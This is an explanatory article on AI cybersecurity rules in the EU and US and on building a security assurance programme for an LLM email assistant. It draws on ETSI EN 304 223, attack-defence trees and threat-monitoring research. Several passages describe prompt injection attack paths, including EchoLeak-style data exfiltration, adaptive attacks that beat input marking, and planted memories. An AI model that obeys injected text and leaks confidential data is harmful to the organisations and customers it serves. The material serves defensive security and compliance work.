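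The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* says that cybersecurity risks cannot all be eliminated and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while most defences against prompt injection remain unreliable, but the standard's effectiveness then depends heavily on how critically someone reviews the justification.

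The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional ones to other standards. To tell them apart, Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI.

By this test, the draft standard would cover only part of EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, because ordinary software flaws let the data out. The compromised LiteLLM package was also a conventional problem. A provider who followed only this standard could deal with every AI-specific vulnerability and still lose data through the display program.

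Companies whose systems aren't high-risk may voluntarily use the draft or ETSI EN 304 223, a separate European standard on baseline security for AI. The email assistant's owner could therefore follow the same five steps without being legally required to.

The draft is not yet a standard. The public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments, closed in mid-July 2026, and there seems to be no public result yet. In June, the catalogue entry gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. After publication, the Commission still has to assess the text. Providers who follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

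### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models that companies rent to build their own applications. Article 55 requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk, meaning that their most powerful capabilities could harm public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The cybersecurity requirement has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment didn't postpone it.

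The accompanying recital lists accidental leaks of the model, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and ways around the model's safety measures. Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" includes the attacks listed in Article 15. The provider must also test the model with simulated attacks and document the results.

Article 55 requires the makers of the largest models to keep them secure, but it sets no level of accuracy, so the duty doesn't depend on how often the models are right. Nolte and colleagues point out that the article contains no corresponding duty of robustness. They see this as a gap, since general-purpose models also perform worse on noisy or unfamiliar data.

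Article 55 gives limited protection to a company that builds on such a model. The model's provider must guard against theft and jailbreaks, but it doesn't decide which mailboxes the company's assistant can open. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice to help model providers comply, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

A third EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, sets binding cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which include most software sold in the EU. The requirements apply whether or not a product is high-risk or uses AI. A supplier that sold the email assistant as a software product could have duties under this law even though Article 15 didn't apply. As adopted, most of the law's duties begin on 11 December 2027.

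Some products fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under a paragraph that the 2026 amendment added to the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The European Parliament and Council explain that this holds only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A manufacturer whose declaration dealt only with conventional software flaws would still have to address data poisoning. The paragraph doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, which the manufacturer must demonstrate separately.

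### NIST's voluntary guidance

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. The nearest equivalent is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It puts accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable", which it treats as the basis for the other qualities of a trustworthy system. It covers resistance to attack separately, under "secure and resilient". The examples there are similar to those in Article 15 and include data poisoning, adversarial examples and the theft of models or training data.

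NIST's terms don't exactly match the European ones. NIST uses "resilience" to mean a system's ability to withstand unexpected harmful events and recover from them, whether or not anyone caused them. An overloaded server or a corrupt attachment could therefore be a problem of both robustness and resilience for NIST, but under the AI Act it would be only a robustness problem if nobody had attacked the system.

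NIST is also developing more specific guidance on security. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks, and defending against attackers who use AI. Only the first of these concerns attacks on applications like the email assistant.

NIST's control overlays are more detailed. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls, such as access limits and logging rules, and an overlay is a set of those controls adapted to one type of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents working together, and AI developers.

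US federal agencies must use NIST's catalogue for their own information systems, so the overlays may affect them more than other organisations. A private company does not have to use the catalogue unless a contract requires it. The profile and the overlays were both at an early stage when NIST issued these documents, so a buyer who wants to write either into a contract should check for a newer version.

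### Vague thresholds

The most common complaint about Article 15 is that the level of security it requires is unclear. For example, two suppliers of CV-screening systems might measure attack success rates of 1 and 10 percent under the same conditions, and both could claim an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity.

Nolte and colleagues find further ambiguities in the Act's wording. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, which suggests a stricter standard for robustness than for security. They think this may be because a provider has more control over its own errors than over attackers. The Act also does not define "consistent" performance or "model flaws". Article 55 requires "adequate" security where Article 15 requires "appropriate" security, although the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both.

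Article 15 requires technical and organisational measures for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Much of the protection against attacks is organisational, such as deciding who approves an agent's actions. The Act partly closes this gap by requiring companies that use a high-risk system to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. The draft standard also covers organisational solutions, though its annex on organisational controls contains only recommendations.

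Under the Act, the right level of security depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and some residual risk is acceptable. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 15 and encourage the development of benchmarks. The draft standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is good enough.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Harms differ too much for a single maximum attack success rate, and a number in the law would soon be out of date. But the provider makes the first judgement about what is appropriate, and with a CV screener, rejected candidates suffer if that judgement is too generous. The analysis by Nolte and colleagues also predates the draft standard and, as they acknowledge, any experience of applying the rules. How vague Article 15 is in practice will depend largely on the criteria in the final standard.

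### Late standards

The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a public enquiry had a positive result, the standards bodies could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

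The cybersecurity standard will miss even the later target if it appears in January 2027 as planned. A provider of a CV screener would then have less than 11 months to apply it before the duties begin, and the Commission's assessment of the standard would take up part of that time.

The faster process also gives critics less influence. If the standards bodies skip the vote on prEN 18282, a commenter who used the enquiry to ask for more on language models may have to wait for a second edition. CEN-CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the measures are temporary. However, taking part isn't free, since DIN (2026) charges at least 149.80 euros for the draft. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the process is. The Commission answered that it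 reviews finished standards before giving them legal effect.

Parliament and the Council accepted that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and postponed the duties. Postponement is fair to providers, who would otherwise have had to guess what the law required, but it leaves job applicants without the protection of Article 15 for another 16 months. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

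### Overlapping duties

A connected toy with an AI safety component might have to comply with toy safety law, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers complain that they have to test and document the same thing several times.

The European Parliament and Council say the AI Act adds to product safety laws without duplicating them, because it addresses risks specific to AI, including poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. They still took steps to reduce the overlap. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws that protect people at least as well can apply instead of AI Act requirements. It must also request standards that let a manufacturer satisfy both sets of rules together and, by 1 August 2027, publish guidelines on combining them. For machinery, the Parliament and Council moved the AI requirements into the machinery law.

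These steps should reduce paperwork, but treating compliance with one law as compliance with another is risky. An older product law may require a manufacturer to show that a toy works reliably, but not that its AI resists manipulation by strangers. The amendment allows an exemption only if it doesn't lower the overall level of protection, so the Commission will have to compare the laws requirement by requirement and check resistance to attack separately from reliability.

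## What would a security assurance programme for AI software do?

European and American rules leave a company to decide how much security an AI application needs, so the company must be able to defend its decision to customers, auditors and perhaps a court. Security assurance is confidence that a system meets its security requirements, justified by evidence that others can check. An assurance programme is the work that produces this evidence, from the first design discussion until the company has retired the application and deleted its data.

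### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers often present assurance in three parts. The claim states what the system will or won't do, the evidence consists of records such as test reports and code reviews, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the email assistant, part of the case might read:

- Claim: a stranger who can only send email can't obtain the confidential price list through the assistant.
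- Argument: when a reply goes outside the company, ordinary code limits the search tool to a folder of documents approved for customers, so the reply can't contain the list. When an employee asks an internal question, the program that displays the answer loads nothing from outside addresses, which closes the route that EchoLeak used.
- Evidence: a reviewer's report on the code, the current folder permissions, and a record of 200 failed attempts to get around the two limits.

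Writing the argument down makes its assumptions visible. This argument depends on nobody putting the price list in the approved folder, so the company has to make somebody responsible for the folder. Writing it down also shows which evidence is welcome but not needed for this claim, such as a supplier's report that its model resists 98 percent of attacks.

### ETSI's 13 principles

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) offers a framework for such a programme. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, adopted the standard in December 2025. Wired-Gov, a British site for government announcements, reports that ETSI built on the UK government's code of practice for AI security.

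The standard has 13 principles in five phases:

- Design: train staff, design for security as well as performance, assess threats, and keep people responsible.
- Development: protect assets, infrastructure and the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test.
- Deployment: inform users.
- Maintenance: update and monitor.
- End of life: dispose of data and models.

ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. For the email assistant, the model supplier and the company's own software team are both developers, because the team built an application around the model. The IT department is the system operator, and the records manager is the data custodian.

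In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a company can ignore and still conform. Of the standard's 72 provisions, 49 include a "shall" and 23 only a "should". Seven of the ten provisions on testing and monitoring are only recommendations. For example, operators must test a system before deployment and log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends that they use independent security testers and analyse the logs.

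The table arranges the main duties into an eleven-step programme. A company would have to go beyond ETSI's minimum in several of the steps.

| Step | Responsible | Document | Decision it supports | ETSI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suitability | Operator or developer | Assessment of need and risk | Whether to use a language model | Shall |
| 2. Assets | All three roles | Inventory | What to protect | Shall |
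| 3. Threats | Developer and operator | Threat model | Which attacks to address | Shall |
| 4. Requirements | Developer and operator, with the data custodian | List of requirements and pass marks | What counts as secure enough | Shall resist attacks; no level given |
| 5. Permissions | Developer and operator | List of permissions | What the application may reach | Shall |
| 6. Suppliers | Developer and operator | Supplier assessment | Which model and software to use | Shall |
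| 7. Testing | Developer and operator | Test report | Whether to release | Shall; independent testers "should" |
| 8. Monitoring | Operator | Logs and alerts | When to investigate | Shall log; "should" analyse |
| 9. Incidents | Developer and operator | Reporting policy, incident plan, recovery plan | When to switch functions off | Shall |
| 10. Retesting | Developer | New test report | Whether to adopt an update | Should |
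| 11. Disposal | Developer or operator, with the data custodian | Record of deletion | Whether retirement is complete | Shall |

### Suitability and assets

Before anyone creates an AI system, ETSI requires a written assessment of the problem to solve, the security risks and the ways to reduce them. The timing matters because few companies will decide after a year of development that a language model was the wrong tool.

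The entry for the email assistant might list answering customers' questions as a suitable use, because staff can correct a bad reply, and changing a customer's bank details as unsuitable, because one successful attack could divert a payment. The company therefore builds the assistant without the ability to change bank details and leaves those changes to a conventional web form.

Besides the servers, databases and accounts listed in an inventory of conventional software, a language model application has developer instructions, a model version, a searchable index of documents and perhaps stored memories. ETSI requires the application's inventory to show how such assets depend on each other. It also recommends logging every change to the developer instructions, since altering one sentence can change how the whole application behaves.

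A sample entry reads, "Developer instructions, version 14. Owner: software team. Sent to: model supplier. Contains refund limits but no passwords." The contents matter because users can sometimes extract these instructions, so the company decides to assume an attacker may read them.

### Attack-defence trees

ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and recommends that threat models cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe a method. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) proposes attack-defence trees and applies them to a healthcare assistant that uses medical records to answer questions from patients and clinicians.

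An attack-defence tree starts with the attacker's goal and works backwards to the steps that lead there. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed, sometimes in a fixed order. The analyst attaches each defence to the step that it makes harder. For the price list, a path through the tree would have four steps in order:

1. A stranger's text enters the model's input, through an email or a shared document.
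2. The model follows the text. A filter may prevent this.
3. The search tool opens the price list. The restriction to approved documents prevents this for outside replies.
4. The list leaves the company, either in the reply or through the display program. Each exit needs its own defence.

The tree shows that the company can stop an attack by outside reply at the third step even if the filter fails. It also shows that a defence on replies does not address the display program.

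Nagaraja and Bahsi also put numbers on the steps, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way to rate software flaws. Its score for how easily someone can exploit a flaw is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV depends on how close the attacker has to be to the system, AC on how complex the attack is, PR on what access the attacker needs beforehand, and UI on whether a user has to do something. An easy attack over the internet that needs no account and no action by a user scores the maximum, 3.89. For systems that don't exist yet, the researchers use the scores of known flaws that resemble each step.

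The highest score counts when an attacker has alternatives, because the attacker will choose the easiest, but the lowest counts when several steps must all succeed, because the hardest step limits the attack. For prompt injection, the researchers considered five ways to gain control of what reaches the model: a stolen login, a hijacked computer, a malicious user, a stolen access key and an intercepted connection. They then compared sets of defences and ranked the effort each would take from 1 (a small change by one engineer) to 4 (a programme across the organisation).

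| Defences | Score for gaining control of the input | Score for the injection itself | Score for the whole attack | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Clean and mark the model's input | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

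Human approval is the most expensive measure, but it doesn't lower the overall score once the five ways in are protected. Nagaraja and Bahsi count this as a practical advantage of the method, because a company can see when it is about to pay twice for the same reduction. They would still consider human approval for actions with serious consequences.

These results don't transfer to the email assistant. A stranger can attack it by email without stealing a login or hijacking a computer, so protecting all five ways in would leave this attack as easy as before. The company can't block email from strangers, because the assistant exists to answer it, so the company has to put its effort into the later steps.

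The scores also rest on assumptions that tests have contradicted. The researchers raise the complexity factor from low to high when developers mark outside text, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat such marking almost every time. Because low and high are the factor's only values, a limit enforced by ordinary code could score no better on complexity than marking does.

Another rule makes systems look safer than they are. If half the ways in are easy and half are hard, Nagaraja and Bahsi treat the next step as hard and call this conservative, but an attacker would take an easy way in. The researchers describe their scores mainly as a tool for ranking and comparison, and even for that the tree seems more useful.

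The tree for the redesigned email assistant might include this entry: "A stranger forges a customer's address. The assistant sends that customer a reply whose content the stranger has influenced." The fixed plan described earlier doesn't prevent this, since it sends each reply to the address on the message. The company decides that it needs to check the sender.

### Requirements, permissions and suppliers

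A requirement should name the threat it addresses and say how a tester will recognise failure. ETSI requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but gives no measure, so the company has to supply its own. Two entries for the email assistant might be:

- "The assistant replies only if the mail server has verified the sender's address. Addresses forged senders. Pass mark: no exceptions, confirmed by code review."
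- "A stranger may get the assistant to send a misleading reply in at most 5 percent of attempts. Pass mark: the upper end of the estimated range is below 5 percent."

The first entry requires a deterministic safeguard. A measured rate is acceptable for the second, because staff can correct a misleading reply after they notice it. The data custodian provides the rules on who may see which documents, and ETSI recommends that developers verify they have implemented these rules.

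ETSI requires developers and operators to grant the system only the permissions it needs to function. Developers must also manage the risk from abilities the application doesn't use, such as a model's ability to read images in a text-only application. The company's permissions entry is: "Search: approved folder only, when replying outside. Send: one reply, to the verified sender. Calendar: no access. Images: removed before the model reads the message." Administrators can apply this list, and an auditor can compare it with the actual settings.

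Models from suppliers need to be checked for quality and resistance to attack, and separately for tampering. For the first check, ETSI requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. This protects buyers from relying on a figure that the supplier measured on different tasks. For the second, developers who hand over model components must publish cryptographic hashes, which are short values computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. A customer can recompute the hash of a downloaded model, but not of a model that runs on the supplier's machines.

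For the email assistant, the company might record that the model's supplier reports 2 percent attack success with 15 attempts, while the company's own rerun on email tasks, without its safeguards, found 7 percent. It might also record that the contract requires 30 days' notice of changes and that other software is fixed at exact versions. The company chooses the supplier despite the higher figure because its most important limits on the assistant don't depend on the model. Fixing versions guards against altered releases like those of LiteLLM.

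### Testing before release

ETSI requires developers to test what they release and operators to test again before deployment, when the application has its real tools and permissions.

Independent testers are worth paying for, even though ETSI recommends but does not require them. A software team tends to test the attack routes it considered when designing the defences, and it may dismiss flaws that outsiders can combine, as happened with ChatGPT Agent.

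The email assistant's test report might contain this entry: "Outside testers with full knowledge of the defences made 200 attempts to obtain the price list, and none succeeded. Of another 300 attempts to cause a misleading reply, 6 succeeded." The observed rate of misleading replies is 2 percent, and the true rate for attacks of this kind probably lies between about 0.7 and 4.3 percent. The assistant meets the pass mark for misleading replies and, after the code review, the pass mark for forged senders.

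### Monitoring

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that companies should treat attacks and failures as normal operating conditions. They borrow from the teams that watch office computers for signs of intrusion and respond when they find one. Their paper divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's request to the final answer, and lists what to record for each of 14 kinds of threat. Some of these records would suit the email assistant:

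| Record | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| Source, date and hash of each retrieved document | A planted or altered document |
| User, query and document for each retrieval | Access to a file the user has no right to see |
| Tool used, values passed to it, and who made the request | An unusual amount or recipient, or someone exceeding their authority |
| Steps, tokens and tool calls per request | An attempt to run up costs |
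| Changes to stored memories, with their author | A planted memory |
| Important actions without a recorded approval | A way around human review |

These records let an investigator connect events across stages, whereas a filter examines one text at a time. In EchoLeak, each step resembled normal activity, but a log linking the steps would have shown that a stranger's email and internal documents entered the same request, and that the answer then contained an outside web address.

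Zhang and colleagues also suggest planting unique made-up strings in one customer's data and watching for them in another customer's answers. The company could put such a string in the price list and have the mail server block any message that contains it. This would catch a copied file, but not a reply that restated the prices in new words.

Monitoring has drawbacks. Harmless messages can look suspicious, so strict alerts waste staff time, while loose ones miss attacks. Using another model to inspect every text slows the application down, so the researchers propose checking texts with fast, fixed rules first and using a model only for doubtful cases. Logs may contain the private information that the company is trying to protect, so it has to mask sensitive fields and restrict who can read the logs.

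Zhang and colleagues make an argument and report no experiment, so they don't show how many attacks these records would catch. They also leave out attacks on training and flaws in conventional software. A company that followed only their list could miss a password theft like the one through LiteLLM.

The entry for the email assistant is: "Alert when the assistant requests a file outside the approved folder during an outside reply. The code refuses the request. The security team reads the message within one working day." A refused request does no harm, but it may be the first sign that somebody is trying to break in.

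### Reports, incidents and retesting

ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report a flaw. A private report gave Microsoft time to fix EchoLeak, but a researcher who can't find where to send a report may give up or publish the flaw at once.

Developers and operators must also create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team should rank each alert by severity, reconstruct the sequence of events and find the original cause. It can then disable a tool or return to an earlier model. A lasting repair may require new instructions or further training, whereas a flaw in conventional software usually needs only a code fix.

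ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, but restoring a backup can also restore an attack. If someone planted a false refund rule in the document index last month, a backup made last week will include it. The team needs to know when the document containing the rule arrived before it can choose a safe backup.

A sample incident entry reads: "An outside researcher reports that an approved web service forwards requests to any address. Administrators blocked all web content in answers within 20 minutes. Logs for the past 90 days contain no record of earlier use." The company keeps the content blocked until the software team removes the service from the approved list.

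ETSI requires a new review of threats whenever someone introduces or changes a setting, but it only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. A careful company would make both mandatory. It might record, for example, that it tested a new model version with 300 old attacks and 100 new ones, found that misleading replies rose to 11 percent, and kept the old version. The new version may write better replies, in which case an accuracy test alone would have favoured it.

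### Disposal

When a company retires a system, ETSI requires developers or operators to involve the data custodian and securely delete the relevant data and configuration. Deleting only the application isn't enough, because the document index may still hold the contents of every email, the supplier may have kept copies of requests, and a model trained further on company data may reproduce some of it.

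The final entry for the email assistant is: "Deleted: index, memories, logs older than the legal minimum. Cancelled: the assistant's mailbox access and supplier account. Supplier confirmed deletion in writing." The records manager can use this entry to decide whether the retirement is complete. The supplier's written confirmation is the weakest evidence in the entry, because the company can't check the supplier's storage.

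### The release decision

The company should make its release decision before monitoring begins but after planning it, because the decision relies on the alerts and the incident plan. A short release statement for the email assistant could read:

- Decision: release to 40 customer service employees.
- Enforced by code: the approved folder, the check on the sender, and the ban on outside web content.
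- Residual risk: a stranger may get the assistant to send that stranger a misleading reply. At 2 percent of an expected 500 hostile messages a year, this means about 10 replies, with a plausible range of 4 to 22. New kinds of attack could raise the number.
- Reason for accepting it: every reply states that only a named employee can confirm discounts and refunds, and staff review a sample each week.
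- Accepted by: the head of customer service.
- Valid for: six months, or until the model, tools or permissions change.

The head of customer service signs because that department would bear the loss, while the software team has an interest in releasing what it built. ETSI warns operators that AI systems will retain a higher risk even with controls in place. It also requires operators to tell users about threats that developers couldn't resolve, so the 40 employees should know that a stranger's message can influence a reply.

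The price list has no percentage under residual risk because the company relies on code to enforce that limit. The remaining risks are that somebody files the list in the wrong folder or that the reviewer missed a fault. The records manager checks the folder each month for misfiling.

### What an accuracy programme would share

A company that already measures accuracy has part of this programme in place.

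| Step | In an accuracy programme |
|---|---|
| Suitability | Shared: can the company tolerate wrong answers? |
| Assets | Mostly shared: models, instructions and data, but not passwords |
| Threats | Missing, because no one is trying to cause errors |
| Requirements | Shared form, with a maximum error rate |
| Permissions | Missing; wider access may even improve answers |
| Suppliers | Partly shared: compares quality but doesn't look for tampering |
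| Testing | Shared form, with a random sample instead of an opponent |
| Monitoring | Partly shared: tracks wrong answers and gradual changes |
| Incidents | Partly shared: handles complaints, but not intruders |
| Retesting | Shared |
| Disposal | Missing, because a retired system gives no wrong answers |

Monitoring for security overlaps considerably with monitoring for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues include misinformation and gradual changes in a model's behaviour among their 14 threats, and a record of retrieved documents helps explain a wrong refund rule whatever its cause. The two programmes can share an inventory and a retest date.

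Accuracy and security are most likely to conflict over permissions. The accuracy team may ask for the system to have access to older mail to improve its replies, and the security team will want to refuse. If each team reports only its own score, nobody weighs the better replies against the larger leak an attack could cause, so the operator has to decide and record why.

### How somebody else can check

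ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing whether a system conforms. In January 2026 that document was still in development, according to Wired-Gov, so a buyer who wants to name it in a contract would need to check for a published version. Its approach will probably resemble that of ETSI's earlier *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), which sets out how to assess connected household devices against both mandatory and recommended provisions. If TS 104 216 does the same, an assessor would also report whether a company used independent testers.

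ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) can help companies with the individual duties, though its scenarios and practical examples are for the standard's immediate predecessor. ETSI also plans a report that applies the standard to generative AI. According to IoT Insider, its topics include misinformation and copyright as well as confidentiality, so readers will again have to distinguish false content from attacks.

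A conventional audit describes a system on one day, but the system's model or document store may change the next week. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) therefore specifies automated checks throughout a system's life. The specification applies to AI rules in general, not only to security. The company selects the rules it has to meet, turns them into measurable requirements, then collects evidence continuously and updates its conformity status. It can assess itself, bring in a third party or seek certification.

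For the email assistant, the rule might be ETSI's duty to limit permissions. The measurable requirement would be that no reply sent externally includes a file from outside the approved folder, and software could count violations in the mail log every night. A single violation would change the assistant's status and alert the auditor. TS 104 008 includes a similar worked example, a support ticket assistant that must not leak personal information.

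Continuous auditing works well for limits of this kind, but it can't show whether a threat model is good, and it covers only the metrics someone chose. For example, a nightly count of attachments would have stayed at zero throughout an attack like EchoLeak.

### Where the programme can fail

Much of the evidence is no longer valid once the supplier changes the model. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that developers let operators preview changes and choose between versions. But operators must inform users before an update, which they can't do if the supplier doesn't tell them about it. Even with notice, a company that rejects the new version may have only a few months before the supplier withdraws the old one. It then has to accept the weaker model, find another supplier or switch the assistant off.

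Customers also can't inspect a model they rent. Zhang and colleagues point out that outsiders who can see only inputs and outputs often can't determine why an incident happened, and they ask cloud providers to offer controlled access to more information. Until providers do, a company should base its most important claims on parts it controls, such as the search tool and the mail server.

Much of the work costs the same whatever a firm's size, so small firms pay more per user. Suppose a threat model and an outside test cost 30,000 euros together. A firm with 10 users would pay 3,000 euros per user, while one with 3,000 users would pay 10. The small firm could reduce the cost by buying a finished product and relying on its supplier's tests, but ETSI recommends but doesn't require that developers share their findings. A narrow application needs a shorter programme. For example, there is little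 to test in an assistant that drafts replies from a public price list and can't send them.

None of the main documents behind this programme measures its cost in money or its effect on breaches. ETSI lets operators consider the cost of a control but gives no figures. Nagaraja and Bahsi ranked costs by their own judgement and calculated the benefits but did not test them. A manager can therefore justify individual measures, such as fixed software versions, more easily than the programme as a whole.

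A company can also follow every step and still have a vulnerable product. ETSI requires tests but sets no pass mark, so an assistant that failed half its tests could still have complete documentation. Defences can fail too, as three of Microsoft's did against EchoLeak. A buyer who receives a certificate of conformity should still ask for the test report and for the list of limits that ordinary code enforces.
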